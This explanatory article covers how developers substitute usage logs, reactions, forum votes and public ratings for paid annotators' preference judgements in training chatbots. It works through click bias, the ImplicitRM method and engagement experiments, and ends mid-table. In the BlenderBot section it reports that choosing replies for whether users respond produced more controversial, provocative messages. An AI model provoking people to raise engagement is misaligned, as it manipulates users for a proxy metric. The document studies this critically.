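# Usage Logs and Public Ratings as Substitutes for Human Preference Data

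## What human preference data are and what can replace them

Human preference data are records of people judging, at the request of a researcher or company, which of several responses from an AI system is better. Developers of large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these judgements to train and compare models. The people who judge, called annotators or labelers, are recruited, given written instructions, and usually paid.

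Collecting human preference data is slow and expensive, but any chatbot with users also produces other evidence of what people prefer. Users copy an answer or ignore it, press a thumbs-up, or complain in their next message. Members of internet forums upvote each other's replies, and visitors to public websites vote on anonymous models. Such a record becomes a proxy signal when a developer uses it in place of an annotator's judgement. It is hard to judge how well the replacement works, because annotators' choices are themselves a fairly noisy measurement of what people value.

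### From a choice to a trained model

Some tasks, such as doing a sum or writing a program that must pass tests, can be checked automatically, but much of what people ask of a chatbot cannot. Nobody can write down a formula for a good condolence letter, but most people who read two can say which is better. Judging is easier than writing, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this as a core reason why preference data work so well. The book's title is also the name of the training method, usually shortened to RLHF.

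The classic example is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote sample answers, which the team used to teach the language model GPT-3 the basic format of following an instruction. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts yielded many times that number of comparisons.

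The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model altered to read a prompt with a response and return a single number. In the last step, GPT-3 answered further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limited how much GPT-3 changed to raise its scores. The team reported that this improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger.

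The Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores, connects the annotator's choice to the reward model's number. Each response has a score *r*, and the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

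Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The program adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty.

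### Training use and evaluation use

Developers can use human judgements in training, to change a model, or in evaluation, only to compare a finished model with another, perhaps to decide which to release. The same dataset or reward model can serve both purposes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart, then used it both to forecast how new chatbots would fare and as a reward in training.

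A quirk in evaluation data distorts a ranking, but a quirk in training data can become part of the model's behaviour, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this hedging came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

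### What the designer of a study decides

Whoever runs a preference study makes at least five choices:

- who judges
- which prompts they judge
- which alternative responses they see
- what question they answer
- whether they can see one another's answers

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a recent example, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons built at the chip company NVIDIA. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions contributed. Those judging science questions needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed experience as software engineers. The choice of annotators seems to have affected the judgments. Annotators from one vendor tended to give firm verdicts, while those from another hedged. The team thinks this may reflect how each vendor trained its staff, or easier prompts in the second group.

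The prompts came from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. For part of the dataset, the team sampled them by topic and complexity so that no single kind of request would dominate. Two different models from a pool of 17 responded to each prompt. For a developer training one particular model, Lambert instead recommends comparing responses from that model or its close relatives, since each model's responses have their own patterns and the judgements need to cover them.

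Annotators compared two responses using six grades, from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, or said that neither was valid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the internet but not consult a language model. Instructions can also change with the purpose of the data. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

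There is some evidence that annotators follow the guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which covers an earlier dataset in the same series, used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave. About 90% of the reasons concerned qualities close to those in the guidelines, such as correctness, and only 5.9% concerned style. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who have just read the guidelines know which reasons are expected of them.

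Three to five annotators judged each HelpSteer3 item independently. The team kept the three verdicts that lay closest together and discarded items on which even those three differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the team acknowledges that much of this must come from the discarding. Independence matters because discussion makes people converge, so their verdicts are no longer separate pieces of evidence. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement was about 95%.

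### How good annotators' judgements are

Without heavy filtering, two annotators often disagree. Ouyang et al. and Stiennon et al. both report agreement of about 73%, compared with 50% by chance. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) reports a small check of 50 comparisons per task, in which two of the paper's authors agreed on 80% of comparisons for helpfulness and 60% for summaries.

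Agreement between annotators varies from pair to pair, which an average doesn't show. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes one pair of summaries that split its annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. If only one person had judged each pair, both records would simply show one winner and one loser. Most comparisons for InstructGPT were judged by just one contractor each, because of cost. As a rough estimate, if all pairs were equally hard and judges chose independently, 73% agreement would mean that the favoured response wins 84% of votes, so about one label in six would go against the majority.

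Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, and a choice alone doesn't show which. Adding annotators would average out the carelessness but would not remove the biases they share. Lambert lists biases towards longer answers, certain formatting, responses that open well, and responses that flatter the user or agree with them.

InstructGPT's labelers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess from the text alone what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of paid people, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that the procedure assumes that preferences exist, that numbers can capture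 them, and that a higher score means better behaviour. It adds that scholars have long disputed the measurement of preferences, and it advises treating a reward model as a target for optimisation and not as an accurate picture of human values. That seems right, and it applies equally to a reward model built from clicks.

### Why developers want substitutes

The obvious reason to replace human preference data is cost. Estimates for a single human comparison vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, puts it at $0.10 to $0.70. Banerjee and colleagues calculated $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing an earlier project's labour bill by its number of samples. Lambert puts the going rate in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and counts a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor among the smaller ones.

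The volume of human preference data is also limited. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over roughly nine months. Usage logs accumulate passively and need no labelling, which is why *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) recommends them.

But cost and volume alone do not justify using logs, because a language model can compare responses and is a cheaper labeller. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per example for conversations that one model generated and another judged. At every matched budget up to $1,000, models trained on this synthetic data did at least as well as models trained on human data. Human data did better only on helpfulness, at a budget of $13,000, and for two of the three models tested. An AI judge also scored the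 results, which might favour AI-labelled data, although in a small check it agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but share the labelling model's biases.

A log can record a real person's response to an answer they needed, which an AI judge cannot provide. Such responses matter because, as Han and colleagues argue, annotators following a guideline may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. This is the strongest reason to take proxy signals seriously, provided that the log preserves the user's judgement.

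### Five families of proxy signal

Behaviour in use covers what people do with a response without meaning to rate it, such as copying it, continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. It can be as fine-grained as mouse movements and gaze, which *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded from 59 paid workers.

Reactions are the thumbs and emoji that users deliberately attach to responses. They are rare; on Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a heart.

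Users can express their opinion of an answer in a follow-up message, for example by writing that it missed the point. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a study of personalising models from such messages, treats them as indirect evidence of user satisfaction, which cannot be observed directly. It also notes that a user may send a follow-up simply to move on to the next step of the task.

Forum votes are upvotes on replies that people wrote to each other. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for instance, draws on existing Reddit data.

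Head-to-head public votes come from sites such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and votes for one or declares a tie.

The table compares these families on the five choices above. "Yes" means that the researcher, or the company running the product or site, still makes the choice.

| Source of judgements | Who judges | Which prompts | Which alternatives | What question | Whether judges see others' answers |
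|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited annotators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behaviour in use | No | No | Partly: picks the model, but the user normally sees one response | No question | Yes: chats are private by default |
| Reactions | No | No | Partly: as above | Partly: picks the buttons | Yes: as above |
| Follow-up messages | No | No | Partly: as above | No question | Yes: as above |
| Forum votes | No | No | No: members write the replies | No: site custom decides what a vote means | No: running totals are usually visible |
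| Head-to-head public votes | No | No | Yes | Yes, but without detailed guidelines | Yes |

These categories overlap somewhat. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses and asked them to choose one, which is the same task annotators do, but without training or instructions.

Researchers can also recover some control after collecting the data by discarding some of it. To build a test set from Chatbot Arena for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) drew 50,000 votes so that each of 20 models appeared equally often, and removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. They kept 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. This kind of selection changes the mix of votes, but it cannot add votes on prompts that users never entered.

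The column on alternatives matters for training because the Bradley-Terry formula requires a winner and a loser. Forum votes and head-to-head votes can supply both, but a heart or a copied paragraph applies to a single response, with no rejected response to compare it with. A developer can still train a model to predict the signal itself, as Han and colleagues did by labelling each message 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. However, this also assigns a 0 to every message that a user liked but did not mark.

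## How a recorded action relates to an unobserved preference

This problem arose with search engines long before chatbots. Clicks on search results are free and plentiful, but people sometimes click a poor result or skip a good one, so it isn't obvious how well clicks reflect their preferences. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) investigated this by tracking students' eyes while they used Google.

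### Clicks on search results

Each student answered the same ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, using whatever Google queries they chose. The eye tracker recorded which results they looked at. Five other people then judged how promising the titles and snippets on each page looked. These judges saw the results in random order, so Google's ranking could not influence them.

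In a second phase, the team secretly altered the rankings. One group of students saw Google's normal ranking, another saw it with the top two results swapped, and a third saw it in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything.

Students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. This could be because Google usually puts the better result first, so the team compared the clicks with the judges' opinions. The comparison covers pages on which a student clicked just one of the top two results. Under the normal ranking, students chose the first result 19 times out of 20 when the judges thought it better, and 5 times out of 7 when the judges preferred the second. Under the swapped ranking, the figures were 15 out of 16 and 10 out of 17. If only quality mattered, students would have picked the better result equally often in either position.

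The team called this trust bias, because students seemed to rely on Google to put good results at the top. A longer report on the same study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), more cautiously treats the effect of position as established and trust as a conjecture about its cause. Clicks also depended on the other results on the page. Students who saw the reversed ranking clicked results that the judges had placed lower on average, so they apparently accepted worse results when those at the top were poor.

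It is therefore hard to judge a single result from a click, but clicks can still be used to compare results. Suppose a student clicks the first, third and fifth results. Students mostly read from top to bottom, and they had looked at the second result 83% of the time before clicking the third. So the student probably saw the second result and skipped it, which suggests that they preferred the third. By the same reasoning, they preferred the fifth to both the second and the fourth. The rule that a clicked link is preferred to a skipped link above it agreed with the judges in 80.8% of cases, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges and 50% for guessing. Agreement was similar under the altered rankings, at 79.6% for swapped and 83.0% for reversed.

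These samples were small. The first phase produced usable eye-tracking data for 29 students and the second for 16, of whom six saw the normal ranking, five the swapped one and five the reversed one. All were undergraduates, with an average age of about 20. The stated margin of ±3.6 points on the 80.8% was calculated as if every comparison were independent, although one page of results often yielded several.

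A rule for inferring preferences from clicks can also agree with judges because of the ranking rather than the user's choices. The team tried another rule, that a clicked link is preferred to the unclicked link just below it, and the rule agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time in the first phase. But Google's order was already fairly good, so the rule would have agreed 62.4% of the time even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time. When the team reversed the ranking, the rule agreed with the judges only 70% of the time.

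The rule about skipped links above avoids this problem, but it can only produce evidence against the order on the screen. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, warn that algorithms trained on such pairs tend to reverse the ranking without a correction.

The rule also does not apply to most chatbot logs, because a user who copies a response has usually seen no other response to skip.

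### Liking and acting

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, by researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities, tackles the single-response case. The paper takes copying as its example and splits it into two parts:

Y = Y* × T

Y is the action recorded in the log, 1 if the user copies the response and 0 if not. Y* is the latent preference, 1 if the user likes the response and 0 if not. T is 1 if the user is in a position to act on liking a response and 0 if not. Someone writing a report will probably copy a useful paragraph, while someone chatting for fun has no reason to copy anything. Y is the product of Y* and T, so it is 1 only when both are 1. The possible values of Y* and T give four groups of cases.

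| Group | Y* | T | Y | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | A student copies a useful explanation into their notes |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | The student wanted something to copy, but the explanation is poor |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | Someone enjoys a joke and carries on chatting |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | Someone dislikes a joke, and would not have copied a good one either |

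Three of the four groups look identical in the log. A developer who treats every uncopied response as bad mislabels the third group.

The absence of a recorded action is sometimes informative when the log also shows what the user did next. In the Google study, students often clicked nothing, rewrote their query and then clicked a result. The 2007 report found that in 85% of cases, judges preferred the page students eventually clicked to the top result they had ignored. A copy log on its own doesn't show what users did next.

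Statisticians call this kind of problem positive-unlabelled learning, because some cases carry a positive label and the rest carry none. Medical records are a standard example. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that a patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) defines the propensity of a true positive as the chance that it receives a label. When copying is the label, the propensity is the chance that a user who likes a response copies it.

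If propensity were the same for every response, silence would do little harm to a ranking. Every copy rate would understate liking by the same factor, and the best-liked responses would still come out on top. The trouble starts when propensity varies. Suppose that users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and copy half of those they like. They like 80% of its chat replies but copy only 5% of those. The log then shows copy rates of

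- 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% for factual answers
- 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% for chat replies

Users like the chat replies more, but a reward model trained to predict which replies users copy would score the factual answers far higher. A chatbot trained on that reward could learn to answer casual remarks with reference material.

### How ImplicitRM trains a reward model

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes ImplicitRM, a method that estimates liking and acting separately. It places two small neural networks on top of an existing language model. For each prompt and response, one network estimates *p*, the probability that the user likes the response, and the other estimates *t*, the probability that the user acts. The first network becomes the reward model, and the developer discards the second after training.

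Training repeats three steps.

1. The program uses the current *p* and *t* to work out how likely each case is to belong to each group. A copied response certainly belongs to the positive and active group. The program divides an uncopied response among the other three groups.
2. It adds up the groups in which the user likes the response. For an uncopied response, this gives

   P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

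The numerator is the probability of liking without acting, and the denominator is the overall probability of no copy. It then trains the first network with these probabilities as labels, and the second with the probability that the user was active.

With the true figures for chat replies, *p* is 0.80 and *t* is 0.05, so the formula gives 0.76 / 0.96, or 79%. The program therefore counts an uncopied chat reply as 79% liked and 21% disliked. For factual answers, the figure is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. Not copying is stronger evidence of dislike for factual answers because users who like them often copy them.

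The penalty for each case is the same kind of logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit ordinary reward models. If *w* is the probability from step 2 (or 1 for a copied response), the penalty is

−[w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p)]

The program holds *w* fixed while it updates the networks, so that they cannot reduce the penalty by changing their own labels. It then recalculates *w* and starts again.

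The paper proves that this objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the penalty a developer would calculate if they knew every user's true preference. The proof holds only if the group probabilities in step 1 are correct.

### Why the log alone cannot separate liking from acting

That condition assumes away the hardest part of the problem. The 4% copy rate for chat replies is what 80% liking and 5% copying would produce, but 10% liking and 40% copying would produce it too:

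0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%

In the first case, users like the chat replies more than the factual answers, and in the second, the chat replies are terrible, but both cases produce the same log. Data from another million conversations would make the 4% figure more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

Working through the training steps by hand shows that they can leave the starting estimate unchanged. Suppose the networks start by estimating that users like 10% of chat replies and copy 40% of the ones they like. The formula then gives 0.06 / 0.96, so the program counts each uncopied reply as about 6% liked. The 4% of replies that users copied count as fully liked, and the other 96% count as about 6% liked. The average is 10%, the same as the starting estimate. Starting from 80% and 5% gives back 80% by the same calculation.

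Other starting points also lead to answers that fit the log perfectly but may be wrong. If both estimates for chat replies start at 50%, the steps lead to 20% liking and 20% acting, because the formulas treat *p* and *t* identically. The steps can even lead to the conclusion that users like everything and 4% of them copy. Bekker and colleagues, who described a very similar procedure in 2018, showed that filling in the missing labels with a model's own expectations can give a perfect score to a model that labels everything positive.

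This calculation treats chat replies as a single category. A real network takes the text of each response as input and must apply one set of rules to all of them, which excludes some combinations. Whether it excludes enough to recover liking from the log depends on what one assumes. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, note that this recovery is "clearly impossible in general". But they prove that it is possible if liking and acting each follow a logistic curve, a formula in which each feature of a response raises or lowers the probability according to a fixed weight.

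Even then, the log can determine two curves but not which one describes liking and which describes acting, so the two estimates might be swapped. Furmańczyk and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the weights for liking are larger in total. ImplicitRM uses two networks that have the same design and are more flexible than logistic curves, so the formulas and the log are not enough to reliably distinguish liking from acting. Training might still produce roughly correct estimates, but that would be due to the networks' design and starting values.

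Bekker and colleagues suggest a different assumption, that propensity depends on fewer features than liking does. For example, the chance that a user copies a reply they like might depend only on the type of request, while liking depends on everything in the response. All chat replies would then share one propensity. The developer would still need a way to estimate it, such as a set of chat replies that every user is sure to like. If users copied 5% of that set, the propensity for chat would be 5%, and dividing the overall copy rate of 4% by 5% would imply that users liked 80% of chat replies. The assumption is plausible in some products, but the developer cannot confirm it from the log.

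### Other assumptions behind the model

ImplicitRM also assumes that a copy always means approval, although the paper acknowledges that users sometimes click by mistake. People may also copy a wrong answer to complain about it, or copy code to test it. If copies without approval were equally common for all responses, they would shrink the measured differences between good and bad responses but not reverse them. Joachims and colleagues prove a version of this for search, where a fixed rate of mistaken clicks leaves the best ranking unchanged as long as relevant results get more clicks than irrelevant ones. But copies without approval may not be equally common, since failing code probably gets far more of them than a bad poem does.

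A further assumption is that, for a given prompt and response, a user's propensity to act is unrelated to whether they like the response. This seems doubtful because people like responses to different degrees. Suppose 90% of users mildly like one response and 10% of those users copy it, while 50% love another and 40% of those users copy it. The second response is copied more often (20% versus 9%), although fewer people like it. A model could fit these rates by assigning the second response a higher propensity. But propensity would then depend on the same qualities that make people like a response, which undermines the idea of separating propensity from liking by modeling propensity with fewer features.

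User-specific factors can also mislead a reward model, according to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, which analyses preference data as a problem of cause and effect. For instance, programmers may copy more than other users and also receive more answers containing code. A model trained on copies could then treat code as a sign of a good answer, when the code only indicates that the user is likely to copy.

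### Results on simulated feedback

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* used three datasets with explicit ratings instead of real copies. HelpSteer was rated for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality (by GPT-4), and PKU-SafeRLHF for severity of harm. The paper split the ratings at the median into liked and disliked, and treated these labels as the true preferences. It then hid some of the labels to imitate a log, trained reward models on the rest, and tested whether they could predict the original labels.

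The table gives R² scores, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Dataset | Treating silence as dislike | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Older methods also achieved most of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive approach. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the rival method SelectMix had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM but a lower R². The reward models were also used to train two chatbots to be safer. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, one chatbot scored 0.84 after training with the naive reward model, 0.91 with the best rival and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

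These results show that treating silence as dislike is a bad idea. They provide much less evidence about varying propensity, because of how the simulation worked. The team set the chance of acting at 100% for liked responses and 50% for disliked ones. This breaks the paper's assumption that acting is independent of liking, but harmlessly, since a disliked response produces no copy either way. The team then hid liked responses at random until a chosen share remained visible, which gave every liked response the same propensity, whether it was a factual answer or a joke. So the simulated log seems to lack the pattern that makes factual answers look better than chat replies.

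The paper reports that accuracy fell when the team froze the network that estimates the propensity to act, and it takes this as evidence that propensities varied. A simpler explanation is that the frozen network may just have been stuck at the wrong overall rate.

The simulated users also signaled their preferences unusually often. The share of liked responses that led to a signal ranged from 10% to 90% across the tests. ImplicitRM's advantage was greatest at 10%, where its R² on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 higher than that of the naive approach. Real signals can be much rarer. On Meta's chatbot, for example, users give hearts to one message in a thousand.

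### Correcting for known propensities

If a developer does know the propensities, the correction is simple. When users copy only one in 20 of the chat replies they like, each copied reply stands for 20 liked ones. Inverse propensity weighting therefore multiplies each recorded signal by 1 divided by its propensity. With 1,000 responses of each kind in the earlier example:

- 300 copied factual answers × 2 = 600 liked answers
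- 40 copied chat replies × 20 = 800 liked replies

Both totals are correct. But the other 19 liked replies that each copied reply represents are still in the log, among the uncopied replies. To avoid counting them as disliked, Bekker and colleagues count each copied reply as 20 likes and minus 19 dislikes. The 960 uncopied replies initially count as dislikes, and subtracting 40 × 19 leaves 200, the correct number of dislikes.

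Weighted estimates are only as accurate as the propensities behind them. If the developer believed the propensity for chat was 40%, it would estimate only 100 liked replies from the same 40 copies. Large weights also make the results unstable, since one accidental copy of a chat reply would count as 20 users liking it.

Joachims and colleagues studied this trade-off with simulated clicks on search results, where the propensity is the chance that a user looks at a given position. An algorithm that ignored position barely improved with more data, because extra clicks repeated the same bias. The weighted version kept improving until it came close to an algorithm trained on complete human judgements. With little data, ignoring position worked better because the weights added so much noise. Capping the weights makes the results more stable but introduces some bias. Overestimating a small propensity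 did little damage, but underestimating one could make the results worse.

### Learning propensities from random variation

It is hard to measure how much position affects clicks from a search engine's ordinary log, because the engine puts the results it scores highest at the top. If the top result gets more clicks, either its quality or its position could be responsible. Moving results at random makes position independent of quality, so the effect of position can be measured separately.

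Joachims and colleagues measured how much attention each position in the results gets on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top article with one at a random position among the first 21. If 20% of users click an article in first place and 5% click the same article in sixth, then the sixth position gets about a quarter as much attention as the first. The lowest positions got roughly 12% as much attention as the top. The team used these estimates to weight 21 days of ordinary clicks, then trained a new ranking algorithm on the weighted clicks. It significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned algorithm in a live comparison.

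Without such swaps, even a huge log may not be enough to separate a document's quality from the effect of its position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses a common type of model that adds a score for a document's quality to a score for its position. If each document appears in only one position, the model can raise the quality scores of all documents in second place, lower the score for second place by the same amount, and predict the same clicks. This is the same ambiguity as with the chat replies. To remove it, some documents must appear in more than one position, and these overlaps must link all the positions. Having similar documents in different positions can also work. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) found that large real-world datasets can fail to meet such requirements, and proposed deliberate swaps as one way to fix them.

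Randomizing the order of results does not correct for important information missing from a model. In simulations, Hager and colleagues withheld from the model some of the information used in the original ranking. The estimates were biased even when the order was fully random, and the bias grew as the order became less random.

The method is harder to apply to a chatbot that shows one response at a time. A company could give a random half of its users a more prominent copy button, which makes copying easier without changing the response. Suppose that copying of chat replies then doubles from 4% to 8%. This shows that the button doubled the propensity, but not whether it rose from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. In search, such ratios are enough because the aim is to compare positions. Comparing factual answers with chat replies requires the actual propensity for each. The experiment can still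 set a lower bound on the share of replies that users like. If a very prominent button raised copying to 12%, users would have to like at least 12% of the replies, provided that they never copy what they dislike.

The company could also randomise which of two models responds, so that both receive similar requests from similar users. If users copied only replies they liked, and copied the same share of liked replies from each model, then copy rates of 4% for one model's chat replies and 5% for the other's would mean that users liked the second model's replies 25% more often. But users may copy more replies from a model that puts its answers in boxes, because boxes are easy to copy. The company would have to ask some users to find out how many replies they like.

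## Behaviour in use: conversation length, accepted suggestions and eye movements

Users keep chatting or leave, accept suggested code or ignore it, and read some answers more closely than others. Developers and researchers have used all three behaviours as training data.

### Conversation length and regenerated replies

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters for entertainment. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models on the app's logs, using automatically assigned labels. Under one rule, a reply was good if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. With that number set at two, the last two replies in every conversation counted as bad and all earlier ones as good. Under another rule, a reply was bad if the user pressed a button to regenerate it and good otherwise.

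Both rules mislabel some replies. Every conversation ends, so even someone who stops chatting because their bus has arrived produces two bad labels. Users may also regenerate a good reply out of curiosity, or put up with a poor one. Regenerating gives the user a second reply to the same message, so a developer could pair the discarded reply with the one the user kept, but Irvine and colleagues labelled each reply separately.

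The team used the reward models to choose between replies and left the chatbot unchanged. For each message, the chatbot generated four candidates and the app showed the one with the highest score. In a 30-day A/B test, the team assigned groups of about 10,000 new users to one of three reward models or to none. The table gives the changes relative to no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Users still active on day 30 |
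|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model trained on continued conversation lengthened conversations most but raised retention, the share of users who come back, least. The model trained on regeneration barely lengthened conversations, but its gain in retention was twice as large. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so this difference is probably real. Similarly, *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that users of Microsoft's chatbot Zo who had the longest sessions had fewer of them, although this is only a correlation.

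Conversation length also depends on things other than the replies. Irvine and colleagues found that a one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. When people use a chatbot to get something done, a long conversation may mean that they haven't done it yet. In a health-coaching service described in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), the average rating fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on. Even in casual conversation, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) reports that ratings of one social chatbot rose with the number of turns and then dropped, perhaps because the chatbot ran out of new material.

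The Chai experiments all measured engagement, so they can't show whether the chosen replies were good for the people reading them. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) looked at the chatbot's replies themselves, using 3.1 million messages that Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023. The labels they tried included whether the user replied, whether the user's reply had at least 20 words, and whether it had at least five words and was rated joyful by an automatic classifier.

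They also tried using a count of all the user's later messages as a label, but their models predicted it correctly less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they dropped it. Their results on conversation length therefore concern only the user's next message.

For each conversation, BlenderBot generated 20 candidate replies and a model trained on one of the labels picked the best. Crowdworkers compared the chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply. An AI judge then checked 200 replies per method for undesirable properties, and its answers agreed with the researchers' over 90% of the time.

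| Label used to choose replies | Crowdworkers preferred new reply / ordinary reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | 32% / 33% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote at least 20 words | 43% / 31% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User wrote a joyful reply | 36.5% / 27% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for a reply of any kind produced more controversial messages, and crowdworkers saw no improvement. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to get a reply. Asking questions is another, and the share of messages that sought information rose from 32.5% to 47.5%. Slightly more messages were off-topic. The evidence on unfriendliness is weak because the difference between 12.5% and 9% is only seven messages (25 versus 18). The rise in controversial messages, from 34 to 49, is more convincing but could still be partly due to chance.

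Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial messages, though the team notes that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. The team never released these versions to users, so it is unknown whether the provocative messages would have kept people talking.

### Accepted code suggestions

A code completion tool shows a suggestion in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it. Acceptance is easy to log, but programmers can decline a suggestion in many ways, and tool developers count these differently. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a training system that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes any other edit. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) uses a cancel rate that counts only pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor. Continuing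 to type therefore counts as a rejection under the first rule but not as a cancellation under the second.

The company Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, directly on these choices. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

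0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The training method needs data from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects users' choices and updates the model, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub reports similar changes for a Copilot feature that proposes edits to existing code. It trains the feature's model on grades from a large reasoning model and uses acceptance only to compare candidate models in A/B tests. Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate roughly estimates the change in total accepted suggestions, if the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same.

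| Release (2025) | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
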